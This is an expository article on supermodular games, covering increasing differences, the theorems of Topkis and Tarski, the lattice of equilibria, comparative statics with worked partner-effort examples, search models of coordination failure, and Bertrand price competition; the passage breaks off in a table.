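# Supermodular games: existence and stability of equilibrium when players' payoffs have increasing differences

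## Orders, increasing differences and the definition of a supermodular game

A supermodular game is a game in which each player gains more from raising their own action when the other players raise theirs. A trader gains more from searching for business partners when others are searching too, and a depositor has more reason to withdraw money from a bank when others are withdrawing. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990), the central paper on the subject, lists price competition, arms races, bank runs and the spread of new technologies among the applications. To recognise a supermodular game, one has to know which actions count as higher and whether a player's gain from choosing a higher action grows as others choose higher actions. It is largely unnecessary to assume, as economists usually do, that payoffs are smooth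 and concave.

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a numerical payoff for each player that depends on everyone's actions. A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff given the others' actions. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of actions, one per player, in which everyone plays a best response. It is pure if nobody randomises. Some games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The loser could always have won by turning their own coin over, so no pair of sides is an equilibrium.

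### Orders and lattices

When an action is a single number, a higher action is a larger number. When an action has several parts, such as a price and an advertising budget, one pair usually ranks at or above another only if it is at least as large in both parts. So (3, 2) lies above (1, 2), while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are unranked. This is a partial order: every element ranks at least as high as itself, x ≥ y and y ≥ z imply x ≥ z, and two different elements cannot each rank above the other. A partially ordered set with no unranked pairs, such as the real numbers, is a chain.

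The join of two elements, written x ∨ y, is the smallest element at or above both. The meet, x ∧ y, is the largest element at or below both. In the plane, two unranked points are the upper-left and lower-right corners of a rectangle. Their join is the upper-right corner and their meet is the lower-left corner. For example, the join of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (1, 1), and their meet is (0, 0).

A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements have a join and a meet. A full rectangular grid of pairs is a lattice, but the set of points with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 is not. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and any point above both has coordinates summing to at least 2. A fixed budget of money or hours imposes this kind of constraint, making two activities compete even if they would help each other. In *Supermodular Games*, Yildiz (2024) therefore treats the lattice condition as complementarity in the constraints,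 meaning that doing more of one activity must not prevent a player from doing more of the other. The elements of a lattice need not be numbers. For example, the subsets of any set, ordered by inclusion, form a lattice whose joins are unions and whose meets are intersections.

Complete lattices and sublattices both matter later. A lattice is complete if every subset of it, not just every pair, has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound in the lattice. Every finite lattice is complete. The numbers strictly between 0 and 1 form a lattice that is not complete, because none of them is an upper bound for the whole set. Adding 0 and 1 makes it complete. A sublattice is a subset that contains the join and meet of any two of its elements, as defined in the larger lattice. A subset can be a lattice on its own without being a sublattice, and Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the four points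 (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2). These form a lattice in which the join of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (2, 2), the only one of the four points above both. In the plane, the join is (1, 1), which is not one of the four points, so they are not a sublattice of the plane.

### Increasing differences

The idea of complements is older than its use in games. Calciano (2011), in *The complementarity foundations of industrial organization*, starts from Paul Samuelson's account of tea and lemon. The two are complements for a drinker if adding both brings at least as much benefit as the sum of the benefits from adding each alone. Write u(x, t) for the drinker's utility from x of lemon and t of tea, and let x′ > x and t′ > t. Then

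[u(x′, t) − u(x, t)] + [u(x, t′) − u(x, t)] ≤ u(x′, t′) − u(x, t).

Cancelling and rearranging gives

u(x′, t) − u(x, t) ≤ u(x′, t′) − u(x, t′).

The left side is the gain from more lemon when there is little tea, and the right side is the same gain when there is more tea. A function that satisfies this for all such x, x′, t and t′ has *increasing differences*, meaning that the gain from raising one variable does not fall when the other rises. Rearranging the inequality shows that the relation is symmetric, so if tea makes lemon more worthwhile, then lemon makes tea more worthwhile. This symmetry holds only within a single payoff function, and since each player in a game has their own, one has to check increasing differences for each player separately.

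As an example of such a check, suppose two traders each spend 0, 1 or 2 days searching for partners. A trader's payoff is their own days times the other's days, minus 2 for their own first day and another 1 for their second.

| Own days | Other searches 0 days | Other searches 1 day | Other searches 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 | 1 |

Going from 0 days to 1 changes the payoff by −2, −1 and 0 across the columns, and going from 1 day to 2 changes it by −1, 0 and 1. Both rows of differences rise, so their sum, the change from 0 days to 2, also rises. The payoff therefore has increasing differences, and since the traders are in the same position, this holds for both.

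The best responses to 0, 1 and 2 days are 0, 0 and 2. They never fall as the other trader searches longer, so the actions are *strategic complements*. If best responses fall when others do more, the actions are *strategic substitutes*. The terms come from *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985), which studies firms whose actions in one market change their costs, and so their rivals' behaviour, in another. Strictly, the terms describe best responses, whereas increasing differences is a property of payoffs. The next section proves a theorem of Donald Topkis that derives strategic complements from increasing differences. The game in the table has two pure equilibria, one where nobody searches and one where both traders search for two days.

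Increasing differences does not determine whether players gain or lose when others do more. Suppose that, through crowding, each day one trader searches also lowers the other's payoff by 5. Every column of the table shifts by a constant, which drops out of the differences, so the best responses and the two equilibria do not change. But when both search for two days, each trader now gets 1 − 10 = −9 instead of 1, and both would be better off in the equilibrium without search. Calciano notes that Bulow and colleagues distinguished the two properties, using "conventional" complementarity for an effect on total profit and "strategic" complementarity for an effect on marginal profit.

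### Supermodular functions and the derivative test

A function f on a lattice is *supermodular* if, for all x and y,

f(x) + f(y) ≤ f(x ∧ y) + f(x ∨ y).

For a function of two numbers, supermodularity means that the values at the lower-left and upper-right corners of any rectangle add up to at least as much as the values at the other two corners. Those other two are unranked, like "much lemon, little tea" and "little lemon, much tea". This is the same inequality as the one for increasing differences, so the two properties coincide here. Yildiz states the general theorem that a function of several variables is supermodular exactly when it has increasing differences between every two variables and is supermodular within each one, where a single variable may itself be a bundle.

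Game theorists use both terms because increasing differences relates a player's action to the actions of others, while supermodularity in a player's own action relates the parts of that action to each other. For example, if a firm chooses both product quality and advertising, supermodularity requires that better quality make advertising more worthwhile. If an action is a single number, this requirement holds automatically, because the join of two numbers is the larger and the meet is the smaller, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. This is why the table above only had to be checked for increasing differences.

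For smooth payoffs there is a quick test, which Milgrom and Roberts call Topkis's characterization theorem. Let f be twice continuously differentiable on an open set containing a box (a product of closed intervals). Then f is supermodular on the box if and only if

∂²f / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ≥ 0 for every i ≠ j, at every point of the box.

Calciano proves for two variables that increasing differences are equivalent to a non-negative cross-derivative. Increasing differences means that f(x′, t) − f(x, t) rises with t whenever x′ > x. Dividing this difference by x′ − x and letting x′ approach x shows that the marginal payoff ∂f/∂x also rises with t, so its derivative with respect to t is at least zero. Conversely, if the cross-derivative is non-negative, ∂f/∂x rises with t, and so does its integral from x to x′, which is f(x′, t) − f(x, t).

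The test puts no condition on the own second derivatives, ∂²f/∂xᵢ². For example, f(x, t) = xt − kx² has a cross-derivative of 1 for every k, so it has increasing differences whether the returns to the player's own action diminish (k > 0, where f is concave in x) or increase (k < 0).

### The four conditions

Milgrom and Roberts write Sₙ for the set of actions of player n, xₙ for the action that n takes, x₋ₙ for the actions of everyone else, and fₙ(xₙ, x₋ₙ) for the payoff. The number of players may be finite or infinite. The game is supermodular if, for every player n:

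- **(A1)** Sₙ is a complete lattice.
- **(A2)** fₙ is order upper semicontinuous in xₙ for fixed x₋ₙ, is order continuous in x₋ₙ for fixed xₙ, and has a finite upper bound.
- **(A3)** fₙ is supermodular in xₙ for fixed x₋ₙ: fₙ(xₙ, x₋ₙ) + fₙ(yₙ, x₋ₙ) ≤ fₙ(xₙ ∧ yₙ, x₋ₙ) + fₙ(xₙ ∨ yₙ, x₋ₙ).
- **(A4)** fₙ has increasing differences in xₙ and x₋ₙ: if xₙ ≥ yₙ, then fₙ(xₙ, x₋ₙ) − fₙ(yₙ, x₋ₙ) does not fall when x₋ₙ rises.

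The technical condition, (A2), ensures that players have a best response. Order continuity means that when actions increase or decrease along a chain towards a limit, the payoff approaches its value at the limit. Upper semicontinuity is weaker and allows the payoff to jump up at the limit but not down. Suppose a player picks a number from 0 to 1 and the payoff equals that number, except that picking 1 gives a payoff of 0. The action set is a complete lattice, and (A3) and (A4) hold trivially, but no choice is best, because for any choice below 1, a larger number below 1 gives a higher payoff. (A2) excludes this payoff because it drops at the limit. With finitely many actions and players, (A2) holds as long as payoffs are finite.

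Milgrom and Roberts prove that a supermodular, order upper semicontinuous function on a complete lattice has a maximum. Continuity along chains would not be enough without supermodularity, as an example they credit to Michihiro Kandori shows. Take the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) together with the diagonal of points whose coordinates are positive and add up to 1. Any two distinct points on the diagonal have join (1, 1) and meet (0, 0), and the set is a complete lattice. No chain in it has more than three elements, so every function on it is order continuous. But x₁ − x₂ has no maximum there, because it gets arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. This function is not supermodular, since its values at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) add up to 1, while its values at their join and meet add up to 0.

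In most applications, one can ignore these subtleties and check derivatives instead. When there are finitely many players, each chooses from a box, and payoffs are twice continuously differentiable, the game is supermodular if two conditions hold for every player n. The cross-derivatives of fₙ must be at least zero between any two different components of n's own action, and between any component of n's action and any component of another player's. Vives and Vravosinos (2024) start from this smooth definition in their recent survey, *Strategic complementarity in games*.

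They also stress that the order on actions can be the modeller's choice, and the arms race in Milgrom and Roberts bears this out. Two countries build weapons over several periods. If a strategy lists the *stock* of arms in each period, the game is supermodular. Part of the reason is cost: when building quickly is disproportionately expensive, a larger stock this year makes a larger stock next year cheaper to reach, so the two are complements. If a strategy lists the *new* arms bought in each period, the game is no longer supermodular in the usual order. Where extra weapons bring diminishing returns, for instance, buying more this year weakens the case for buying more next year. The countries and the weapons are the same under both descriptions. A failed check may therefore reflect the description, and it is worth trying another one before giving up. (For two firms choosing quantities, turning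 one firm's order upside down is enough.)

### Order in place of concavity

The traditional way to prove that a pure equilibrium exists relies on continuity and convexity. Amir and De Castro (2013), in *Nash Equilibrium in Games with Quasi-Monotonic Best-Responses*, call it the topological approach. Action sets must be compact and convex, which for single numbers means closed intervals of finite length. Each player's payoff must be continuous in all actions and quasiconcave in their own action, which roughly means that it has a single peak or plateau as that action varies. Best responses then vary without jumps, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, or Kakutani's extension to players with several best responses, gives a profile at which every player is responding optimally to the others.

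The two traders show what goes wrong when quasiconcavity fails. Suppose the traders can search for any fraction of a day, with each day's cost spread evenly over that day. Against an opponent who searches for 1.5 days, searching for 0, 1 or 2 days gives a payoff of 0, −0.5 or 0. The payoff is lower in the middle than at either end, so the best responses are 0 and 2 and nothing in between. The best response therefore jumps, and Kakutani's theorem does not apply. Increasing differences still holds, because the payoff is still own days times the other's days, less a cost that depends on own days alone. So by Topkis's theorem, best responses rise with the other trader's days, and any jump is upward. The order-theoretic approach requires best responses to rise, but they do not have to be continuous.

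This is why choices can be indivisible, such as whether a firm opens three factories or four, or whether a person joins a network. Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, also allows strategies that are functions, such as a rule that assigns an action to every piece of private information a player might receive. But this approach requires (A4), which many games fail and the topological approach does not need. Each method covers some games the other does not, and some games fall outside both. Amir and De Castro prove existence for two players with one-dimensional actions when one best response is continuous and increasing and the other has no downward jumps. *On Strategic Complementarities In Discontinuous Games With Totally Ordered Strategies* (2017) relaxes the upper semicontinuity in (A2) for games in which every action set is a chain.

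The theory developed over about a century. Vives traces complementarity for a single decision-maker to Francis Edgeworth in 1881. The mathematics came from logic and set theory. Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, published a theorem on increasing functions that he had found in 1939 and that generalised a result he and Bronisław Knaster had proved in 1927. Topkis (1978), in *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice*, worked out when the solutions of an optimisation problem rise with a parameter (minimising a submodular function is equivalent to maximising its negative, which is supermodular). He applied the method to games in 1979, and economists took it up in the 1980s. In 1985, Bulow and colleagues supplied the vocabulary, and Xavier Vives applied Topkis's games to oligopoly theory in a working paper. Vives (1990), in *Nash equilibrium with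 strategic complementarities*, then analysed equilibrium without assuming quasiconcave payoffs, and Milgrom and Roberts extended the analysis in the same year to learning and to solution concepts other than Nash equilibrium. Work on the foundations continues. Yu (2024), in *Existence and structure of Nash equilibria for supermodular games*, proved two theorems about sublattices that Topkis had announced without proving, and corrected problems in a proof by Lin Zhou about the order structure of equilibria.

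## Partners choosing effort: why an equilibrium exists and how it moves

Two partners run a business. Each chooses an effort of 0, 1, 2 or 3, at a cost of 0, 0.5, 3 or 5.5 respectively, and earns the product of the two efforts minus their own cost.

| Own effort | Other's effort 0 | Other's effort 1 | Other's effort 2 | Other's effort 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
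| 2 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | −5.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The largest number in each column marks the best response. Against efforts of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best responses are 0, 1, 1 and 3. The game therefore has three pure equilibria, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 3), which give each partner payoffs of 0, 0.5 and 3.5. Each unit of effort adds a benefit equal to the other partner's effort. The first unit costs 0.5, and the second and third cost 2.5 each. Effort 2 is never a best response because a partner who gains from the second unit gains equally from the third.

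The payoff has the same form as the two traders' payoff in the previous section, so it also has increasing differences. The game has sixteen profiles, so we can find the equilibria by checking each one. The theorems of Topkis and Tarski imply that at least one equilibrium must exist, and they also apply to games too large to search by hand.

### Why best responses rise

The best response to an effort of 1 is 1. If the other partner moves up to 2, the best response cannot fall to 0. Going from 0 to 1 was worthwhile before, and by increasing differences it is worth at least as much now, so 1 is still better than 0. The same reasoning works for any two actions that are single numbers, as long as there are no ties. Topkis's monotonicity theorem also covers ties and actions with several parts.

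Let f(x, y) be supermodular in x and have increasing differences in x and y. Take y ≥ y′, let x be a best choice at y, and let x′ be a best choice at y′. Then x ∨ x′ is also a best choice at y, and x ∧ x′ is also a best choice at y′. The proof is a chain of inequalities:

0 ≤ f(x′, y′) − f(x ∧ x′, y′), because x′ is a best choice at y′;

f(x′, y′) − f(x ∧ x′, y′) ≤ f(x ∨ x′, y′) − f(x, y′), by supermodularity in x;

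f(x ∨ x′, y′) − f(x, y′) ≤ f(x ∨ x′, y) − f(x, y), by increasing differences;

f(x ∨ x′, y) − f(x, y) ≤ 0, because x is a best choice at y.

The chain starts and ends at zero, so every difference in it is zero. Hence x ∨ x′ gives the same payoff as x at y, and x ∧ x′ gives the same payoff as x′ at y′.

In a game, x is a player's own action and y lists the actions of everyone else. Taking y = y′ shows that a player's best responses to given actions by the others form a sublattice. Milgrom and Roberts prove that under their four conditions this sublattice is complete, so there is always a largest and a smallest best response. Both rise or stay the same when others do more. For the largest, if y ≥ y′ and x and x′ are the largest best responses to y and y′, then x ∨ x′ is also a best response to y. It cannot exceed x, because x is the largest, so x′ ≤ x.

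The theorem ranks whole sets of best responses by what Yildiz (2024), in *Supermodularity*, calls the strong set order. A set A ranks at or above a set B if, for every x in A and y in B, the join is in A and the meet is in B. For example, {1, 2, 3, 4} ranks above {0, 1, 2, 3}. It does not rank above {−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5}, even though that set has the lowest average of the three, because the join of 1 and 1.5 is 1.5, which is not in the first set. Best responses can easily tie. Suppose each partner also earns 1.5 per unit of their own effort. Against an effort of 1, efforts of 1, 2 and 3 now all give a payoff of 2. The best responses to 0, 1, 2 and 3 become the sets {1}, {1, 2, 3}, {3} and {3}, each of which ranks at or above the one before.

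A player who is indifferent between several best responses, both before and after a partner raises their effort, may still respond by lowering their own. Vives and Vravosinos point out that when increasing differences hold strictly, the player never lowers their effort in response, whichever best responses they pick.

### From rising best responses to an equilibrium

The function B takes a profile of efforts and returns each player's largest best response to it. For the partners, B(2, 3) = (3, 1), since the first partner's best response to 3 is 3 and the second partner's best response to 2 is 1. A profile that B leaves unchanged, called a fixed point, is an equilibrium. By Topkis's theorem, B never falls when its argument rises.

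Tarski's theorem needs nothing more. If T is a complete lattice and B is a nondecreasing function from T to itself, then B has a fixed point, and the largest fixed point is

s = sup{x in T : B(x) ≥ x},

where sup stands for the least upper bound. In the game, these are the profiles at which everyone's largest best response is at or above what they are doing already. Call the set of them D. It is not empty, because it contains the lowest profile, from which nobody can go down.

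To prove the theorem, let x be any profile in D. Then x ≤ B(x) by the definition of D, and B(x) ≤ B(s) because x ≤ s and B is nondecreasing. So B(s) is an upper bound for D, and since s is the least upper bound, s ≤ B(s). Applying B to both sides gives B(s) ≤ B(B(s)), so B(s) is in D and B(s) ≤ s. Hence B(s) = s. Every fixed point belongs to D, so s is the largest. The same argument with the order reversed shows that the greatest lower bound of the profiles with B(x) ≤ x is the smallest fixed point.

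For the partners, D contains only (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 3). The profile (2, 3), for example, is not in D because the partner who chose 3 would switch to 1. The least upper bound of D is (3, 3), which is the largest equilibrium. The profiles with B(x) ≤ x are these three and (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), and their greatest lower bound is (0, 0).

When a player has tied best responses, the one played in equilibrium may not be the largest. Such an equilibrium is still in D, so it lies at or below s, the supremum of D. Everyone plays a best response at s, so s is itself an equilibrium and therefore the largest one. The same argument with smallest best responses gives the smallest equilibrium.

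Like the traders' best response, the partners' best response jumps upward, from 1 to 3. An upward jump can remove a particular equilibrium, as it does here with (2, 2), but it cannot remove all of them. A downward jump can remove them all, because if the best response is high when the other player's action is low, and low when that action is high, its graph can pass from above the diagonal to below it without touching it. Vives and Vravosinos describe a version of the theorem for symmetric games in which each player chooses a single number. In that version, an equilibrium exists if a player's best response to a common action by everyone else has no downward jumps. Economists have rediscovered this argument several times.

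### How the equilibria fit together

Topkis proved in 1979 that the equilibrium set has a largest and a smallest element when payoffs are continuous and actions come from closed intervals. He also gave ways of computing an equilibrium. In 1990, Vives found conditions under which the whole set is a complete lattice. Zhou (1994), in *The set of Nash equilibria of a supermodular game is a complete lattice*, extended this result to supermodular games in general.

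When best responses are unique, the result follows from a second use of Tarski's theorem. Let s be the least upper bound, among all profiles, of any collection of equilibria. If z ≥ s, then z is at or above each equilibrium u in the collection, so B(z) ≥ B(u) = u. Since this holds for every u, B(z) ≥ s. So B maps the set of profiles at or above s into itself, and this set is a complete lattice. By Tarski's theorem, B has a smallest fixed point in the set, which is the least equilibrium at or above the whole collection. The same argument with the order reversed gives a greatest equilibrium at or below the collection.

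The least equilibrium above two others need not be their join, however. Suppose two pairs of partners play the effort game separately, and a bookkeeper decides whether to work for both businesses. She earns the four partners' total effort minus 9 if she works and 0 if she does not. The partners' payoffs do not depend on her. In one equilibrium, the first pair plays (3, 3), the second pair plays (0, 0) and the bookkeeper stays out, because total effort is only 6. In another, the pairs are reversed. In the join of these two profiles, all four partners choose 3 and the bookkeeper still stays out. This is not an equilibrium, because total effort is now 12 and she would gain 3 by working. The least equilibrium above both has her working. The equilibria thus form a complete lattice but not a sublattice of the set of profiles. This cannot happen with two players who each choose a single number,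 because Topkis's theorem then implies that the join and meet of any two equilibria are also equilibria.

When a partner has several equally good best responses, the fixed points of B may not include every equilibrium, so the proof has to use sets of best responses. Zhou therefore extended Tarski's theorem from functions, which return one point, to correspondences, which return a set of points. The extension requires these sets to rise in the strong set order and to contain the joins and meets of all their subsets.

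The gap that Yu repaired lies in Zhou's argument that best responses meet this requirement. Zhou moved between order and topology using the interval topology, in which closed intervals generate the closed sets. He relied on two false statements. The first is that a sublattice of a complete lattice contains the joins and meets of all its subsets exactly when it is closed in this topology. The second is that compact sets are closed in it. A counterexample to both is the lattice made of infinitely many elements, no two of them ranked, plus one element above them all and another below them all. Its closed sets are the finite sets and the whole lattice. Removing one of the unranked elements leaves a set that is compact and contains the joins and meets of all its subsets, but is not closed because it is infinite and not the whole lattice.

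Yu recovers the theorem for finitely many players by assuming that the feasible profiles form a closed, compact sublattice. The repaired version also allows one player's choice to restrict what another can choose, which Zhou's did not. The gap matters only for unusual action sets, because Topkis had already proved the complete-lattice result in 1998 for actions made up of finitely many numbers, using a theorem specific to such spaces. A further paper, *Generalization of Zhou Fixed Point Theorem* (Yu, 2024), replaces the topological conditions with the purely order-based continuity condition that Milgrom and Roberts use.

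### What happens when a parameter rises

Suppose an investor offers the partners a bonus b for each unit of their own effort. With three equilibria, the question of whether effort will rise is ambiguous until we specify which equilibrium we mean. Lippman, Mamer and McCardle showed in 1987 that one can choose an equilibrium for each value of a parameter so that the chosen equilibrium rises with the parameter. Milgrom and Roberts identify two choices that always work: the largest equilibrium and the smallest.

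In a supermodular game, the largest and smallest equilibria cannot fall when a parameter rises if each player's payoff has increasing differences in the player's own action and that parameter. The bonus satisfies this condition, because going from x to x′ earns an extra b(x′ − x), which rises with b. Topkis's theorem then applies with y standing for the others' actions and the parameter together, so the largest and smallest best responses rise with b. If B(x) ≥ x held before the increase, it still holds afterwards. The set D can therefore only gain members, and its least upper bound, the largest equilibrium, cannot fall. Similarly, the set of profiles that lie at or above their smallest best responses can only lose members, so its greatest lower bound, the smallest equilibrium, cannot fall either.

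| Bonus per unit of effort | Best responses to 0, 1, 2, 3 | Equilibria | Payoff to each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 1, 3 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (3, 3) | 0, 0.5, 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | (1, 1), (3, 3) | 1.1, 5.3 |
| 1.6 | 1, 3, 3, 3 | (3, 3) | 8.3 |

With a bonus of 0.6, D grows from three profiles to eight, but its least upper bound is still (3, 3). The smallest equilibrium moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and a bonus of 1.6 moves it to (3, 3). It changes only when the bonus passes 0.5 and again when the bonus passes 1.5. The theorem gives the direction of any change but not its size, and the equilibrium may not change at all.

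With a bonus of 1.6, the partners also amplify each other's response. If one partner stayed at 0, the bonus would raise the other's effort from 0 to 1. But the best response to an effort of 1 is 3, so the only equilibrium has both partners at 3.

The middle equilibrium has no such guarantee. In the table, (1, 1) is first the middle equilibrium, then the smallest, and then it disappears. A middle equilibrium can even fall when best responses rise. If the four efforts instead cost 0, 1.2, 3 and 5.2, the best responses are 0, 0, 2 and 3, and the equilibria are (0, 0), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Adding a bonus of 0.3 changes the best responses to 0, 1, 3 and 3, so two rise and none falls. The equilibria become (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 3), so the middle one drops from (2, 2) to (1, 1).

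When effort varies continuously, a bonus that raises players' best responses can lower the middle equilibrium. If the curve showing a player's best response to the other's effort crosses the diagonal three times, it crosses from below at the middle point, so its slope there, ρ, is greater than 1. The bonus shifts the curve up, which moves this crossing to the left. A small upward shift of size d moves it by about d/(1 − ρ), which is negative because ρ exceeds 1. With a slope of 1.5, a shift of 0.01 lowers the middle equilibrium by about 0.02.

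In the example with changed costs, the bonus makes partners who were at (2, 2) want to work more, and their best responses take them up to (3, 3), not down to (1, 1). Vives and Vravosinos give the general result that, after the parameter increases, best-response adjustment from any old equilibrium leads to one at least as high. They also report Federico Echenique's theorem that if one follows an equilibrium continuously as the parameter rises and the equilibrium fails to rise with it, the equilibrium is unstable.

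### When higher equilibria are better

Both partners prefer (3, 3) to (1, 1), and (1, 1) to (0, 0), because each benefits when the other does more. Economists call this a positive spillover. Increasing differences alone would not ensure this ranking, as the example of the crowded traders in the previous section showed.

Milgrom and Roberts need to assume this only for a player who chooses the lowest action. Increasing differences extend it to all the player's other actions, because the gain from choosing a higher action instead of the lowest one does not fall when others do more. Now let y and z be equilibria with y ≥ z. Then

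fₙ(yₙ, y₋ₙ) ≥ fₙ(zₙ, y₋ₙ) ≥ fₙ(zₙ, z₋ₙ),

where the first inequality holds because yₙ is a best response to y₋ₙ, and the second because others do at least as much in y as in z. So player n is at least as well off in y. If this holds for everyone, the equilibria are Pareto-ranked wherever the order ranks them, with the largest the best for all and the smallest the worst. For the partners, the condition is trivial to check, since someone who makes no effort earns 0 whatever the other does.

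If spillovers are negative for everyone, the ranking reverses. If they are positive for some players and negative for others, the two groups disagree about which equilibrium is best. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of a new technology that becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Those whom the old technology served badly most prefer the equilibrium with the widest adoption, while those whom it served well least prefer it.

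Even the best equilibrium can be inefficient. If the cost of effort 3 in the original game rises from 5.5 to 6.5, the best responses to partner efforts of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 1, 1 and 2. The largest equilibrium is now (1, 1), which gives each partner a payoff of 0.5. Each would get 2.5 if both chose 3, but against a partner who chooses 3, an effort of 2 gives 3, so each would cut back. In smooth games, the same problem arises whenever spillovers are strictly positive and the largest equilibrium leaves every player room to choose a higher action. At such an equilibrium, slightly raising one's own action has almost no effect on one's own payoff, while slightly higher actions by everyone else increase it. A small joint increase would therefore benefit every player.

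Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Collaborating with GenAI*, apply this theory to teams that can use generative AI. A manager picks a team, AI does the work of anyone left out, and each member receives a fixed share of what the team produces. AI is free and effort is costly. Output is a sum of products of members' contributions, so members never make each other's contributions less valuable. For a given team and a given use of AI, the members' choice of effort is a supermodular game, and Taitler and Ben-Porat assume that the members play its largest equilibrium, which is the best for all of them. They prove that access to an almost useless AI can cut a member's effort from the maximum to zero. The equilibrium falls because AI here substitutes for effort and lowers its marginal return, which is the opposite of the condition under which equilibria rise. But their example of a complete collapse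 requires the member to be exactly indifferent between all levels of effort without AI, so that selecting the largest equilibrium puts the member at the maximum. If effort cost slightly less, a sufficiently weak AI would change nothing. Choosing the best team is computationally hard (NP-complete), and in 10,000 simulated cases with twelve workers the best team usually had either no members or at least ten. Taitler and Ben-Porat also assert that any two equilibria of the effort game are ranked, but this is false. If output is s₁s₂ + s₃s₄, where the s's are the four members' contributions, there can be one equilibrium in which only the first pair works and another in which only the second pair does. Their analysis only needs a largest equilibrium, which does exist.

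### Search and coordination failure

The effort game is a special case of a model of trade. In Milgrom and Roberts's version, N traders search for partners, and a trader's chance of finding any particular one is proportional to the trader's own effort and the total effort of the others. The payoff is α times own effort times the others' total effort, minus a cost C. With two traders and α = 1, this is the partners' payoff. If C is increasing, it is always an equilibrium for nobody to search. If C is also smooth and convex, there is a symmetric equilibrium at every effort e for which α(N − 1)e equals the marginal cost C′(e). Better technology for finding partners raises α, which can only increase search in the largest equilibrium.

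The model goes back to Peter Diamond's *Aggregate Demand Management in Search Equilibrium* (1982). In Diamond's economy, people come across opportunities to produce at varying costs. They cannot consume what they make, so they must find someone to trade with. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, reduce this to a single round. Each person chooses a cutoff and produces only if the cost turns out to be below it. Consuming someone else's good is worth U, and untraded goods perish. If everyone else uses the cutoff e, the chance of finding a partner is π(e). The expected value of producing is then π(e)U, which is also the best cutoff. When others produce more, trade becomes more likely, which raises both a person's payoff and their best cutoff.

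Suppose each person meets one other at random, so that π(e) is the share of people whose cost is below e. If costs are spread between 0 and U, there are at least two equilibria, one where nobody produces and one where everybody does. If costs are spread evenly, the best response to any cutoff is that cutoff itself, so every cutoff is an equilibrium.

The game has three equilibria when U = 1 and costs cluster around one half, with density 6e(1 − e). The share of costs below e is then 3e² − 2e³, which equals e at the equilibria 0, 0.5 and 1. The expected payoffs there are 0, about 0.09 and 0.5. A subsidy of 0.048 for every good produced raises the best cutoff by that amount. The smallest equilibrium rises from 0 to about 0.06, the middle one falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the largest stays at 1. The middle one falls because the best response is again steep at the crossing, with a slope of 1.5 at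 0.5.

According to the background paper for the 2010 Nobel Prize in economics, which Diamond shared, people who search do not take into account all the benefits and costs they create for other searchers, so the economy can settle in a poor equilibrium. Diamond therefore saw a role for government in steering demand towards the best one. Such a policy might work like a bonus for the partners. A bonus of 1.6 leaves (3, 3) as the only equilibrium, and (3, 3) remains an equilibrium after the bonus ends, so a temporary programme could have a lasting effect. Whether that happens depends on how people adjust, which the existence theorems do not address.

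Cooper and John found the same structure in several seemingly unrelated models of unemployment. Spillovers make equilibria inefficient, and strategic complementarity makes it possible to have several of them. With both, an economy can be stuck at a low level of activity although everyone would prefer another equilibrium, because no one gains by moving alone. Cooper and John call this a coordination failure. The partners at (0, 0) in the original game are in this position, and they would move to (3, 3) if both expected it. The inefficiency at (1, 1) when the third effort costs 6.5 in total is different, because the better outcome is not an equilibrium and partners who merely agreed on it would have reason to break the agreement.

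Cooper and John study symmetric equilibria, assuming that payoffs are smooth and concave in a player's own action. In that setting, strategic complementarity is necessary for multiple equilibria but not sufficient. Multiple equilibria also require the best response to rise at least one for one with everyone else's action at some point. If it rises more slowly everywhere, there is only one equilibrium, but shocks are still amplified. If ρ is the slope of the best response, a change that would lead each person to do one unit more, with the others' actions held fixed, raises everyone's action by 1/(1 − ρ) units in equilibrium.

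They illustrate this with an economy of two sectors whose producers spend half their income on each other's goods. Output in the first sector is m/P + Q₂/2, where m is spending from outside, P is the equilibrium price and Q₂ is output in the second sector. The slope with respect to Q₂ is one half, so an increase in outside spending raises output by twice its direct effect. This is the Keynesian multiplier. Apart from an outcome without any production, the economy has only one equilibrium, so the government cannot steer it towards a better one.

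## Firms setting prices: when the equilibrium is unique

The partners in the previous section could settle at any of three effort levels. In many models of price competition, the same theory leaves only one outcome. Suppose two firms sell similar products, such as two brands of coffee, at prices p₁ and p₂. Firm 1 sells 12 − 2p₁ + p₂ units and firm 2 sells 12 − 2p₂ + p₁. Production costs nothing, and each firm chooses a price from 0 to 6 without seeing the other's choice, a setup economists call Bertrand competition.

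Firm 1's profit is p₁(12 − 2p₁ + p₂). Its cross-derivative is 1, so the game is supermodular. When firm 2 charges more, firm 1 has more customers, so it gains more from raising its own price. Setting the derivative of profit with respect to p₁ to zero gives firm 1's best response, (12 + p₂)/4.

Firm 1 can rule out most prices without predicting firm 2's price. Even if firm 2 charges 0, firm 1 earns more at 3 than at any lower price. By increasing differences, the advantage of 3 is at least as large when firm 2 charges more. Similarly, even if firm 2 charges 6, firm 1 earns less at any price above 4.5 than at 4.5, and the disadvantage is at least as large when firm 2 charges less. Firm 2 can rule out the same prices by the same reasoning. If each firm knows that the other will do this, both can repeat the reasoning with prices from 3 to 4.5.

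| Round of elimination | Lowest remaining price | Highest remaining price |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 |
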